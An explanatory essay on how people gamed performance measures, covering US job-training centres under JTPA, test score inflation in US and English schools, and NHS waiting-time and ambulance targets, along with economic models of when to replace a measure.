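Congress created a job-training programme for poor people with the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982. More than 620 local training centres ran the programme and largely decided for themselves whom to admit and how to train them. The U.S. Department of Labor kept changing the performance measure, usually after local managers had found a way to exploit the old one. Soviet planners, by contrast, rewarded output for decades and mostly adjusted the targets.

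The Act treated training as an investment, so a centre's true performance was how much more its trainees earned than they would have without training. Few government programmes have such tangible results, as Heckman, Heinrich and Smith point out, but nobody can observe what a trainee would have earned otherwise. One experiment estimated this by randomly excluding some accepted applicants from the programme for 18 months. The experiment covered only 16 centres, took seven years and cost over $21 million by one estimate.

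The Department therefore used a quick proxy measure, the share of trainees who had a job on the day they graduated. It set each centre a standard, adjusted for local unemployment and the kinds of people the centre served, and states paid awards to centres that beat theirs.

In 1987 the average award was 7% of a centre's budget and the largest was 57%, according to *The JTPA Incentive System* (Courty and Marschke, 2011). Centres had to spend at least 70% of an award on training. The rest could have raised salaries by roughly 15% at most, but there is little evidence that centres paid bonuses that large. Managers had other reasons to want awards, since a bigger budget paid for more training and a good score helped their careers. Mayors also boasted about the awards. Still, a manager had much less personal income at stake than a Soviet director did.

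| Date | Rule | How centres responded |
|---|---|---|
| Before JTPA, and during a transition in 1982–83 | Employment on the graduation date, which centres could choose freely | Kept unemployed people on their books |
| Early JTPA | Graduation within 90 days of the last training service | Chose the best day within the 90 days |
| 1990 | Employment and earnings over the three months after graduation | Gave people extra help until the three months were over |
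| 1994 | Only jobs of at least 20 hours a week count, and people who were only assessed no longer count | No documented response |
| 2000 | Six months of follow-up, earnings before and after training, and satisfaction surveys | Still chose applicants with the measures in mind |

### Choosing the graduation date

A centre decided when to close a trainee's case, and the Department counted that day as graduation. Under the first rule, an unemployed trainee could count as a failure only after graduating. Some centres kept cases open for two or three years after last seeing the trainee. The Department had introduced the measure before attaching any money to it, so this practice may have begun without a financial reward. Centres may have expected money to follow, or some may have kept untidy records.

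The 90-day rule left less room for delay, but Courty and Marschke found that centres used almost all of it. On average, they graduated people with jobs on the last day of training. They graduated people who found a job within the next 90 days as soon as the job began, and everybody else on the last permitted day. If they hadn't chosen dates this way, their employment rates would have been 20% lower on average.

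This could also have been good for trainees if centres were using the time to help them find work. Their behaviour at the end of the financial year makes that explanation less likely. Suppose three centres have a standard of 64%. Each has graduated 100 people this year and has ten more who have finished training but are unemployed.

| Employed among the first 100 | Rate if the ten graduate next year | Rate if they graduate now | Better choice |
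|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 45% | Now, since the centre misses the standard anyway |
| 66 | 66% | 60% | Next year, to meet this year's standard |
| 80 | 80% | 73% | Now, since the centre meets the standard anyway |

Real centres followed this pattern, graduating unemployed trainees sooner when the centre was far above or far below its performance standard. A trainee's need for help does not depend on how close the centre is to that standard.

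Changing a date doesn't by itself harm a trainee. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011) separates accounting manipulation, which only inflates the score, from gaming that also wastes resources. Courty and Marschke found that the centres that manipulated dates most had the smallest earnings gains per trainee. They infer that monitoring cases took staff time away from training. But poorly run centres may also have had more reason to manipulate dates, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference gaming caused.

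### The later revisions

An early cost measure divided a centre's spending by the number of graduates with jobs. Since budgets were fixed, a centre could improve this figure only by placing more people. For example, a centre with a budget of $1 million would spend $2,500 per job if it placed 400 people, but $2,000 if it placed 500. Help with job applications therefore looked better on this measure than a long course that might have raised earnings for years.

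The Department abandoned the cost measure because of this effect. Courty and Marschke date the decision to 1990 and quote an official notice from that January, but Martínez-Moyano and Marschke give 1992 in *Exploring Change in Organizational Rule Systems*. Companies that sold classroom training had also lobbied against the measure, so officials may not have acted solely on what they had learned from experience.

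In 1990 the Department also stopped using employment on the graduation date and relied on follow-up measures, some of which it had been collecting since the late 1980s. In early 1994, Courty and Marschke asked managers at 16 centres how they had responded. Nine of the eleven who answered said that staff now monitored people until the follow-up period ended. One centre phoned them in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13. Others offered childcare, transport or clothing allowances, or urged employers to be patient with new hires. The help stopped after week 13. Some of it may have helped people stay in work, but much of it seems to have moved the centres' attention from the graduation date to the follow-up date.

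Centres could also improve their results by admitting people who would have done well without training. In a sample of about 6,500 adult trainees, between a quarter and a third already had a job when they started, and many of those still had the same job at graduation and were counted as successes. This could take places from people who needed more help, although Heckman and colleagues found that eligibility rules, applicants' choices and lack of information also affected who took part.

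The Workforce Investment Act, which replaced JTPA in 2000, added a comparison of earnings before and after training. This should make people who already earn well less attractive to centres. But many people enrol just after losing income, and their earnings would partly recover without training. A 2002 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that performance targets might still be the main factor in who got services. Heckman and colleagues add that political demands for continuous improvement probably gave centres a reason to report weaker results early, much as the ratchet effect does.

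Each round took years, and the measures barely changed between the early 1990s and 2000. These intervals reflect how quickly officials noticed problems and agreed on a remedy. They don't show how quickly centres learned to game the measures. Courty and Marschke's evidence on dates doesn't show this either, since it covers what centres did under the 90-day rule, not how long they took to start.

### Does the measure stop tracking the goal?

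Courty and Marschke also proposed a way to detect gaming without observing what managers do. Before the measure is introduced, a centre has little reason to raise its employment rate except by training people well, so centres with high rates should also have large earnings gains. Afterwards, some centres can raise their rates by gaming, so the correlation between employment rates and earnings gains should change. In an invented example, centres C and D start to manipulate graduation dates and spend less time on training.

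| Centre | Earnings gain before | Employment rate before | Earnings gain after | Employment rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | 70% | $1,000 | 70% |
| B | $800 | 66% | $800 | 66% |
| C | $600 | 62% | $500 | 70% |
| D | $400 | 58% | $200 | 74% |

The correlation between the measure and earnings gains falls from 1 to −0.7. A designer who chose the measure because it tracked earnings gains perfectly would now reward the worst centre most. Courty and Marschke conclude that designers can't use a measure's past correlation with the goal to predict how easily people will game it, and have to try it out.

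The results from real data are more tentative. The first version of the study, by Marschke and Courty, reported "some evidence" that the correlation changed after the measure was introduced. In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke (2004) predicted more specifically that gaming lowers the correlation, and found evidence consistent with this. In 2008 they restated the method more broadly in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*.

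The test compares one period before a measure is activated with one period after, so it can't distinguish a sudden drop from a decline over several years. It supports the claim that activation changes what a measure means, but provides little evidence about how long centres take to learn to game the measure.

The correlation can also stay the same despite gaming. If all four centres in the example had added 10 points to their employment rates and their earnings gains had not changed, the correlation would still be 1. A low correlation doesn't prove that gaming has occurred, either. *When Do Regression-Adjusted Performance Measures Track Longer-Term Program Impacts?* (Schochet, 2014) studied Job Corps, another federal training programme, and found no correlation between centres' adjusted scores and their estimated effects on trainees. Such a measure may never have tracked the goal, so the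 test needs data from before activation.

### Learning by shirking

The training centres had to find out how to exploit each new rule, but the records don't show how they found out. Li and colleagues model two possibilities. In the first, a worker can find out which of his two tasks the measure detects only by skipping one and hoping the firm doesn't notice.

If a worker does both tasks, the firm always sees good results. Suppose that the firm fails to catch a worker 80% of the time if he does only the task the measure detects, but always catches him if he does only the other task. A worker who picks one task at random then has a 40% chance of not being caught. If he isn't caught, he learns which task he can skip, and his chance is 80% each time after that. If the firm catches him, it ends the relationship.

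The firm can make this knowledge worthless by replacing the measure, because the new measure may detect the other task. Suppose a worker earns 25 per period. Doing both tasks takes effort worth 10 to him, doing one takes effort worth 2, and he values each period's income at half that of the period before. Honest work, meaning doing both tasks, is then worth 15 + 7.5 + 3.75 + …, or 30 in total. The table compares this with skipping a task for as long as he can and returning to honest work if the firm replaces the measure. The comparison ignores the cost of replacing the measure.

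| Chance of replacement per period | Value of honest work | Value of skipping a task |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 30.7 |
| 20% | 30 | 30.2 |
| 40% | 30 | 29.8 |
| 100% | 30 | 29.0 |

Honest work becomes the better choice when the chance that the measure will be replaced reaches about 29%. Replacing a measure costs money, so the firm has no reason to do it more often.

Li and colleagues prove that the best policy in such cases keeps the chance of replacement the same in every period. Concentrating replacements in the early periods would best deter a worker from shirking at the start, but he could then wait until replacements became rare and begin to experiment. Preventing this in every period requires a constant chance.

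If the worker and the firm care enough about future income, the worker is honest even when the firm never replaces the measure. If they care too little, no replacement policy keeps him honest. Between these extremes, random replacement does, so the firm keeps replacing measures that nobody has gamed. Li and colleagues see a parallel in General Electric, which periodically overhauled its evaluation system from the 1970s on. The parallel is loose, because the company made these changes to emphasize different goals at different times, such as profitability or quality.

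Courty and Marschke suggest a similar remedy for training centres. The Department could check employment on a random date within a long period, so that staff could not prepare for a particular day.

Li and colleagues also consider a measure that sometimes gives honest workers a bad result. A bad result then no longer proves shirking, so a worker who skips a task and scores badly may keep his job and learn gradually from several attempts. The firm may do better to replace the measure after a good result than after a bad one, because a shirker who scored well has learned more.

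### Learning that comes with time

In the second case, the worker has a fixed chance each period of discovering the measure's weakness, even if he always does both tasks, perhaps because he gradually learns how the firm calculates the score. Once he knows, he skips a task until the firm replaces the measure.

Suppose the chance is 20% per period and the firm almost never catches him. The firm earns 10 per period while he does both tasks and 4 once he skips one. A new measure costs 4. Ignoring interest, the firm can compare different lifetimes for the measure.

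| Period | Chance that the worker knows the weakness | Firm's expected profit in this period | Average profit if the firm replaces the measure after this period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 20% | 8.8 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 36% | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 49% | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 59% | 6.5 | 7.2 |

The firm does best by using each measure for three periods. A fourth period would bring in only 7.1, less than the average of 7.5 from starting again with a new measure. If the firm sometimes catches workers who shirk, it should replace the measure a little earlier, because each discovery ends a relationship that still had some value.

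A fixed lifetime for the measure works here because the worker's chance of learning depends only on how long it has been in use. He doesn't take a risk to learn, so the firm can't discourage him by making the knowledge less valuable or by raising his pay. It can only limit how long he uses what he knows. In the first case, he chooses whether to learn by comparing what he could gain from the knowledge with the income he could lose if caught. If his pay rose from 25 to 27, honest work would be worth 34 and skipping a task 33.3, so he would never experiment, even if the firm kept the measure forever. A bonus that made gaming more profitable could have the opposite effect.

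Workers could learn in both ways at once. The fixed-lifetime rule leaves out the temptation to experiment, and Li and colleagues found no general solution when they included it.

In the second case, each worker switches from honest work to shirking in a single step. But in a firm with a thousand such workers, about 200 know the weakness by period 2 and 360 by period 3, so average performance falls gradually. A gradual decline across hundreds of training centres would therefore not show that any one centre learned gradually.

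Li and colleagues think the training centres fit the second case better. Staff could study the rules to work out how to choose graduation dates, and the Department replaced measures only after it had evidence of gaming. An important difference is that the firm in the model knows from the start how quickly workers learn and plans the replacement accordingly. The Department had to wait for auditors and researchers to discover the gaming, so its measures may have lasted much longer than is optimal in the model.

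### Why measures run down

Marshall Meyer, a management scholar, argued in 2002 that measures lose their power to distinguish good performers from bad ones over time. In a passage quoted by Li and colleagues, he writes that people "learned too well how to deliver what is measured rather than what is sought". This process, called perverse learning, should make scores more alike as weaker performers discover how to raise theirs without doing better work.

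Scores also become more alike when weak performers really improve. Meyer describes hospitals replacing overall death rates with measures of how well patients could function, and carmakers switching from counting defects to weighting them by severity. Either change would make sense if nearly everybody had become good at avoiding deaths or common defects.

Real improvement can reduce the correlation between a measure and the goal, even when nobody games the measure. Suppose the true quality of training centres has a standard deviation of 10 points, and chance adds an error to their scores with a standard deviation of 5. The correlation between score and quality is 0.89. If the weaker centres catch up until the standard deviation of quality is 3 points, average quality rises but the correlation falls to 0.51, because chance now explains most of the differences in scores.

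Replacing a measure, like adding an audit measure, can help to separate real improvement from gaming, as with new school tests. People who have become better at the work should do well on any reasonable measure of it, but tricks specific to the old measure stop working. According to Martínez-Moyano and Marschke, the centres' reported results got worse when the 90-day rule came in, and many states asked the Department to drop the rule. The states had their own reasons to object, because the Department judged them partly by those results. But a centre that had always closed its cases promptly would have lost nothing under the new rule, so the decline suggests that part of the earlier success came from delaying graduation.

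## School test scores over the life of a test

Many school systems give the same test every year for several years before replacing it. Pupils often take another test in the same subjects, which researchers can use as an audit measure. They can then track both the rewarded score and an estimate of true performance over the life of the first test.

True performance here is how well pupils have mastered a whole subject. According to *What is the Sawtooth Effect?*, this is what people hope to learn from an exam grade. A test covers only a sample of the subject. When scores rise more on the rewarded test than on other tests of the same subject, education researchers call the difference score inflation.

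*An investigation into the 'Sawtooth Effect' in GCSE and AS/A level assessments* (2016), by England's exam regulator Ofqual, explains this with a vocabulary test, an example from the education researcher Daniel Koretz. Suppose a pupil knows 10,000 of 20,000 words, and the test samples 40 of the 20,000. She should get about 20 right. If her teacher has taught her ten of the sampled words that she didn't know, she should get about 30 right, which suggests a vocabulary of about 15,000 words, although she knows only 10,010.

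### Which methods take years to learn

Schools can inflate scores by shifting teaching time to what the test emphasizes, dropping topics it never covers, or coaching pupils on its question formats. These practices range from legitimate teaching to cheating. Koretz thinks the shift in teaching time matters most.

Shifting time and coaching both depend on knowing the test. A syllabus tells teachers what a new test may cover, but they need several years of past tests to see what it usually covers and how. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) reports that Texas published its questions after each test and wrote new ones for the following year, but kept their format and content very similar. Teachers therefore had more material to coach from each year.

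Other ways of raising scores work from the first year because they don't depend on knowing which question types recur. Teachers can change pupils' wrong answers after the test, schools can keep weak pupils out of it, and pupils can try harder. If score inflation came mainly from these methods, it should rise as soon as the stakes do.

### A district that took its old test again

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-graders in a large, poor, unnamed American school district. Until 1986 the district used a commercial multiple-choice test that they call Test C. From 1987 it used a similar one, Test B. It published each school's results, and people there saw the stakes as high. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 pupils in 36 schools.

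The scores below are grade equivalents for the median school. The scale divides a school year into ten months, so a score of 4.3 means that pupils did as well as typical pupils in the third month of fourth grade.

| | Test C, 1986 | Test B, 1987 | Test B, 1990 | Test C again, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Vocabulary | 3.8 | – | 3.6 | 3.4 |

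Mathematics scores fell by more than half a school year when the district changed tests and then recovered. Most of the recovery came between the first and second years of Test B. Reading scores fell further and regained only one month in three years. The stakes and the time available were the same for both subjects, so neither can explain the difference. Koretz and colleagues had expected more inflation in mathematics because earlier national data showed the same pattern.

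Part of the fall in 1987 came from the scoring, because the publisher of Test B had scored it against a more recent and stronger national sample, so the same performance earned a lower grade equivalent. When Koretz and colleagues scored the 1990 Test C results against a similarly recent sample, the median in mathematics dropped to 3.7.

The median score was 3.7 both on Test B in 1987, when it was unfamiliar to pupils, and on Test C in 1990, when nobody had prepared them for it. The two tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that learning in mathematics hardly changed while the rewarded score rose by six months. The fall on Test C between 1986 and 1990 doesn't show that pupils were learning less, because teachers were still preparing pupils for that test in 1986.

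Pupils might also have done badly on the researchers' tests because nothing depended on them. To check this, Koretz and colleagues gave some pupils a second version of Test B a few weeks after the district's test. Their scores were within one month of the district's results, although practice could have hidden a small loss of effort. Changes in the pupil population don't explain the overall decline on Test C either, since the average share of minority pupils barely changed.

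The researchers also wrote a test with the same content as Test B but different kinds of questions, some of them open-ended. They adjusted for its difficulty using the scores of pupils in two other districts. After this adjustment, pupils in the original district still scored seven months lower in mathematics than on Test B, and three months lower in reading.

Schools varied widely around these medians. One school scored more than three years lower in mathematics on Test C than on Test B, and five of the 36 scored at least a year lower. Another five did slightly better on Test C.

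### Three years of recovery in English exams

Researchers use the term "sawtooth effect" for scores that fall when a test changes and then recover, because the pattern looks like the teeth of a saw on a graph. The job-training centres' reported results also got worse after a rule change, but the school data show how long recovery takes.

Ofqual studied the exams that English pupils usually take at 16 (GCSEs) and at 17 and 18 (AS and A levels). New A levels began in 2010 and most new GCSEs in 2011. Grades alone couldn't show a recovery, because exam boards keep the share of pupils with each grade roughly constant from year to year unless the pupils' earlier results differ. If pupils do better on the papers for other reasons, the boards raise the marks needed for each grade.

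Ofqual tracked the mark required for a grade in over 1,100 AS and A-level units and about 450 GCSE units. It then estimated how many more pupils would have reached the grade each year if that mark had stayed the same as the year before.

| Grade | Year 1 to 2 | Year 2 to 3 | Year 3 to 4 | Year 4 to 5 | Year 5 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCSE, grade A | +2.9 | +1.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 | – |
| GCSE, grade C | +4.2 | +2.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 | – |
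| AS and A level, grade A | +1.3 | +2.9 | +1.5 | +0.4 | +1.2 |
| AS and A level, grade E | +0.4 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

(Changes are in percentage points.)

Ofqual concluded that pupils and teachers take about three years to get used to a new exam. On average, the share of pupils reaching a grade would have grown by around 2 percentage points a year in that period and by about 0.5 a year afterwards. Earlier studies suggested two to four years. The American district's scores seemed to settle after two years. GCSEs began in 1988, and the English results settled after the fourth set of exams.

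The A level figures fit the pattern less well, because improvement was slow in the first year and marks for grade E kept rising. One of Ofqual's explanations is that teachers prioritised the new GCSEs, for which the authorities held schools more accountable. If so, the stakes affected how quickly people adapted to a new exam.

Required marks could also have risen because the papers got easier. Ofqual asked 24 examiners to rank pupils' work from different years, allowing for the difficulty of the questions. Their rankings mostly agreed with the changes in marks, although in geography the examiners saw improvement where the marks suggested decline. Until 2013 pupils could also sit exams in January, which gave everybody more practice and may have shortened the recovery. Some subjects showed no recovery, and the study couldn't measure the initial fall because boards had set grades differently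 before the reforms.

Grades can also rise for many years without schools changing anything. The share of A grades at A level grew every year from 1996 to 2009, while England made no meaningful gains in international tests. When examiners hesitate between two marks for a grade boundary, they tend to choose the lower one, and the next year they start from that boundary and may lower it again. Someone who saw only the grades could easily mistake this for schools slowly learning to game the exam.

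England now has an audit measure, the National Reference Test. According to *Comparable Outcomes* (2017), a guide by the exam board Pearson, the test shows over several years whether pupils' performance is changing nationally. Exam boards can consider its results before they award GCSE grades.

### Harmless familiarity

Some of the recovery in scores after a new test comes from pupils getting used to its format, which isn't gaming. Pupils who don't understand what a question requires score below their real level of knowledge. Ofqual cites work by the education researcher Lorrie Shepard in which pupils did worse when questions appeared in an unfamiliar format, even though the academic demands were the same. A few practice papers can make the format familiar and the score more accurate.

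Suppose a class knows enough to deserve 60 marks every year, but scores 54 in the first year of a new test, then 58, 62 and 64. The rise from 54 to 60 corrects an underestimate, and the rise from 60 to 64 is inflation. The scores alone can't show where the correction ends and the inflation begins. If students are unfamiliar with an audit test, their audit scores will be lower, which makes inflation look larger than it is.

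The adjustment by Koretz and colleagues mostly avoids the second problem, since the pupils in the other two districts hadn't seen the researchers' new test either. But the gap of seven months may still include some harmless familiarity with Test B. Ofqual couldn't separate familiarity from real improvement, but expected familiarity to account for more of the early gains, because people can get used to a test faster than they can master a subject.

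Kentucky introduced a new test, KIRIS, in the early 1990s. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), teachers attributed their own schools' first gains far more to preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. However, their answers don't separate harmless practice from coaching.

### Did pupils learn less?

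A rewarded score can also be inflated while pupils are learning more. Education Week (1998) reported that good results in Kentucky could bring teachers millions of dollars in bonuses across the state, while schools with poor results risked outside intervention. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information*, a 1998 study by Koretz and Sheila Barron, examined whether the state's large gains were real. According to Ofqual's summary, the study found that average scores on the new reading test rose over its first two years, but scores on an established national reading test did not.

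Later results were better. *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997) reported that scores on the state test were still rising in 1997, with the largest gains in reading and mathematics. Kentucky's fourth-graders also improved in reading between 1994 and 1998 on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with no stakes for schools or pupils. The federal government at first doubted this gain because the state had excluded some pupils with disabilities. It accepted the gain as statistically significant after a researcher looked at how similar pupils had done on the state's own test, according to *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999).

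True performance in Kentucky may therefore have lagged behind the rewarded score without falling. The improvement doesn't prove that the state's testing programme worked, because reading scores also rose nationally over the same four years.

Texas had a similar gap between gains on its state test and gains on NAEP. Pupils had to pass the state test to graduate from high school, and the results affected teachers' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Klein and colleagues found that average fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations between 1994 and 1998, depending on pupils' ethnic group. On NAEP, they rose by 0.13 standard deviations for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour.

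In fourth-grade mathematics, NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 between 1992 and 1996, and state scores rose by more between 1994 and 1998. Pupils may have tried less hard on NAEP, but this would hardly affect the gains if their effort was equally low each time. Texas pupils apparently did learn more mathematics, but they improved less than the state scores suggested. Each comparison covers only a start and an end year, so it can't show whether score inflation grew steadily or came all at once.

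Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* contrasts these results with an earlier RAND report that praised Texas's progress on NAEP. Klein and colleagues point out that the earlier report used different data and adjusted states' scores for their pupils' backgrounds. In their own analysis, they found that Texas gained more than the country as a whole in only one of three comparisons.

### Chicago adds stakes to a familiar test

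The English reforms replaced the exams but left schools' incentives much the same. Chicago instead kept the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, which the district had used for many years, and attached serious consequences to it in 1996–97. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) followed pupils before and after this change.

Pupils in grades three, six and eight now had to reach minimum scores in reading and mathematics to move up a grade. Those who failed went to summer school and retook the test. If fewer than 15% of a school's pupils met national norms in reading, the district put the school on probation, and its staff could lose their jobs if results didn't improve.

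Scores were fairly flat between 1993 and 1996. The table shows how far, in standard deviations, later scores exceeded those predicted from earlier trends and pupils' backgrounds.

| Year | Grade 6 reading | Grade 6 mathematics | Grade 8 reading | Grade 8 mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 1998 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 1999 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
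| 2000 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

Other large cities in the Midwest had no similar rise. In Chicago, the gains appeared within a year or two of activation, on a test that schools already knew. Eighth-grade mathematics scores may have jumped early partly because the district introduced the promotion rule earlier for that grade, in spring 1996.

Most of the gains were larger in 2000 than in 1997, although the rules had changed little. Jacob suggests this is because later pupils had spent more years under the policy, and because teachers and pupils may have become better at responding to it. He couldn't separate the two explanations because the whole district adopted the policy at once. The later figures may also be too high, because some of the weakest pupils had repeated an earlier grade and were no longer in these groups.

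Chicago's pupils also took a state test, and their scores on it kept rising but didn't jump. After allowing for earlier trends, Jacob estimates that the policy slightly lowered these scores. In the highest-achieving schools, they were about 0.13 to 0.14 standard deviations below the earlier trend. This is the closest result in these school studies to a fall in true performance, though scores fell only relative to an upward trend.

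Even that may overstate the loss, because the state test was an imperfect audit measure. Newspapers compared schools by its results every year, and in 1995 the state began using them to put weak schools on a watch list. Schools may have been preparing pupils for the state test until the district gave them a reason to prepare for the other test. If so, part of the apparent loss came from the disappearance of earlier inflation in state test scores.

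Jacob also compared answers to identical questions from 1994, 1996 and 1998. The share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic mathematics, such as arithmetic, and by 1.7 points on more complex skills, such as estimation and word problems. Basic skills had more emphasis on the Iowa test than on the state test, so teachers had probably adjusted their lessons to the Iowa test.

In reading, gains did not depend on the type of question, but they were larger towards the end of the test. Correct answers rose by 3.6 points in the first fifth of the test and by 6.7 points in the last fifth, which suggests that pupils kept concentrating for longer. This extra effort isn't gaming if it lets pupils show what they know, and it doesn't take years of practice. Random guessing could explain at most 10% to 15% of the overall gains. Jacob cites other work showing that cheating by teachers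 increased substantially under the policy but accounted for very little of the improvement.

Schools also changed who took the test. By 1998 the policy had raised the share of pupils in special education by 1 to 3 percentage points, mostly in the lowest-achieving schools. Many of these pupils' scores didn't count.

### Comparing high and low stakes

*Source of Lake Wobegon* argues that little evidence shows high stakes cause score inflation, and that much of the case rests on one study of an unnamed district with unnamed tests. This criticism of the 1991 study is fair, because Koretz and colleagues didn't follow a similar district with low stakes over the same years and so couldn't tell how much scores would have risen from familiarity with the test alone.

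Chicago provides better evidence. If familiarity were enough to raise scores, scores on the Iowa test should have risen during the years when little depended on it. They jumped in 1993, when the district introduced a new version, but then stayed nearly flat until shortly before the new policy. Teachers may have already learned all they could about the test, but more likely they had little reason to use what they knew or to study the test more closely.

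The stakes also differed between schools that had used the test for equally long. Schools where fewer than 20% of pupils had met national reading norms faced a much greater risk of probation than schools where over 40% had. Sixth-graders in the weaker schools gained 0.16 standard deviations more in mathematics than comparable pupils in the stronger ones. The weaker schools may have differed in other ways, but Jacob reports that the extra money and monitoring that came with probation had no effect on scores.

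The Iowa test also covered science and social studies, which didn't count for promotion or probation. Scores rose by 0.08 standard deviations in science and 0.05 in social studies, compared with 0.23 in mathematics and 0.17 in reading. The smaller gains could come from familiarity or from better reading, since pupils have to read the questions in every subject.

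## English hospital and ambulance targets since 2000

English ambulance services, like Chicago's schools, were measured for some years before the results had serious consequences. In 1996 the government set them a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but it started to shame and dismiss managers over results like these only after 2000. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland ran their own health services by then and did not adopt this approach, so researchers can compare organisations that did similar work with very different stakes.

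All four countries belong to the National Health Service (NHS), which is free to patients and funded from taxes. Patients pay in time instead. Someone who needs a planned operation sees a family doctor, waits for a specialist, and then waits again for admission to hospital. In the early 1990s some patients waited more than two years, according to Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*

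### How the star ratings worked

In 2001 the Department of Health began giving each hospital organisation, known as a trust, a yearly rating from zero to three stars. The ratings covered ambulance trusts from 2002 and all other types from 2003. The Healthcare Commission, the health inspectorate at the time, published the last ratings in July 2005. Each rating drew on about 50 targets and indicators, but whether a trust failed depended on a few key targets.

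| Service | Key target | Level required |
|---|---|---|
| Planned admissions | Longest wait for a hospital bed | 18 months by March 2001, then 15, 12 and 9 in the following years, and 6 by December 2005 |
| Emergency departments | Share of patients who leave or get a bed within four hours | 90% from March 2003, 98% from January 2005 |
| Ambulances | Share of life-threatening calls reached within eight minutes | 75% |
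| Family doctors | Share of patients offered an appointment within two working days | 100% |

In the final year, an ambulance trust that reached between 65% and 74% of life-threatening calls in time received two penalty points. A trust that reached less than 65% received six, which was enough for a zero rating even if it met every other target.

In 2001 twelve hospitals got no stars. The health secretary called them the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. In 2004 the *Sun*, which had a circulation of over 3 million, ran a two-page spread on the bosses of the nine hospitals with no stars that year. Nurses at one zero-rated hospital asked for changing rooms because people accosted them in the street when they wore their uniforms. Trusts with three stars got more independence from the government and could keep certain surpluses. Bevan and Hood called the system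 "targets and terror", though they note that it was milder than the Soviet version.

Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, suspect that public shame accounted for much of the targets' effect. They describe a Wisconsin experiment in which Judith Hibbard and colleagues published one set of hospitals' quality ratings, sent a second set's ratings only to managers, and gave a third set nothing. The first set made significantly greater efforts to improve than the other two. The published ratings had no significant effect on market shares, and managers hadn't expected any, so fear of losing patients doesn't explain the extra effort. The first two sets had the same kind of information, so the higher stakes of publication probably explain the difference between them. In England, public shame and dismissal came together, so nobody can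 say how much each contributed.

### Reported gains and reported gaming

The official figures improved. The number of people in England who had waited more than 12 months for a planned admission fell from 67,000 in March 1998 to 24 in March 2005 (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*). The share of patients who spent over four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, even though more people were using these departments.

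Over the same years, auditors, inspectors, members of parliament and doctors found many kinds of gaming.

| Date of the report | What it found |
|---|---|
| 2001 | Nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, three of them for about three years or more. The changes affected nearly 6,000 patient records. |
| 2002 | A hospital had put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds, to meet a 12-hour limit on waits for a bed. |
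| 2003 | Spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002 had found errors in waiting-list figures at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. |
| 2003 | About a third of ambulance trusts had altered response times. |
| 2003 | Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until staff were sure of seeing them within four hours. |
| 2003 | A Bristol hospital had met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. |
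| 2003 and 2005 | Emergency departments brought in extra staff and hospitals cancelled operations during the periods when the government measured waits. |
| 2005 | In a survey, 30% of patients could not book a family doctor three or more working days ahead. |

These practices did different amounts of harm. Altering a response time after the ambulance has arrived falsifies the record without delaying anyone, whereas keeping patients outside a hospital delays their care and ties up ambulances that other people need. In Bristol, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years because their follow-up appointments were delayed. There was no target for follow-up appointments, so this harm did not appear in the hospital's rating.

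The dates in the table show when the gaming was examined, and most of it began earlier. The three trusts that had adjusted their lists for about three years must have started around 1998, before star ratings existed. Trusts faced no strong sanctions for missing planned admission targets at that time, although Tony Blair had made shorter waiting lists an election pledge in 1997. Some trusts therefore gamed their figures without the threat of a zero rating, perhaps because of political pressure.

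The table also cannot show how common gaming was. Much of the data came from the trusts themselves, and no agency checked it systematically. Bevan and Hood call this the "audit hole" and suggest that a cynic could see it as deliberate, because ministers also benefited from good figures. Five of the nine trusts that had adjusted their lists were exposed only after pressure from outsiders. Still, after later spot checks at 55 trusts, the auditors concluded that the errors were too small to undermine the national trends in waiting times.

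### How honest managers learn the cost of honesty

Bevan and Hood divide the people who run public services into four types. "Saints" report their own failures even when nobody has asked. For example, in 2000 St George's, a London hospital trust, suspended its heart and lung transplants after a run of bad results. "Honest triers" don't advertise their failures but don't disguise them either. "Reactive gamers" share the government's goals but will game a target if they have a reason and an opportunity. "Rational maniacs" reject the goals and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. Bevan and Hood's example is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients and seems to have been able to stop when he thought he was under suspicion.

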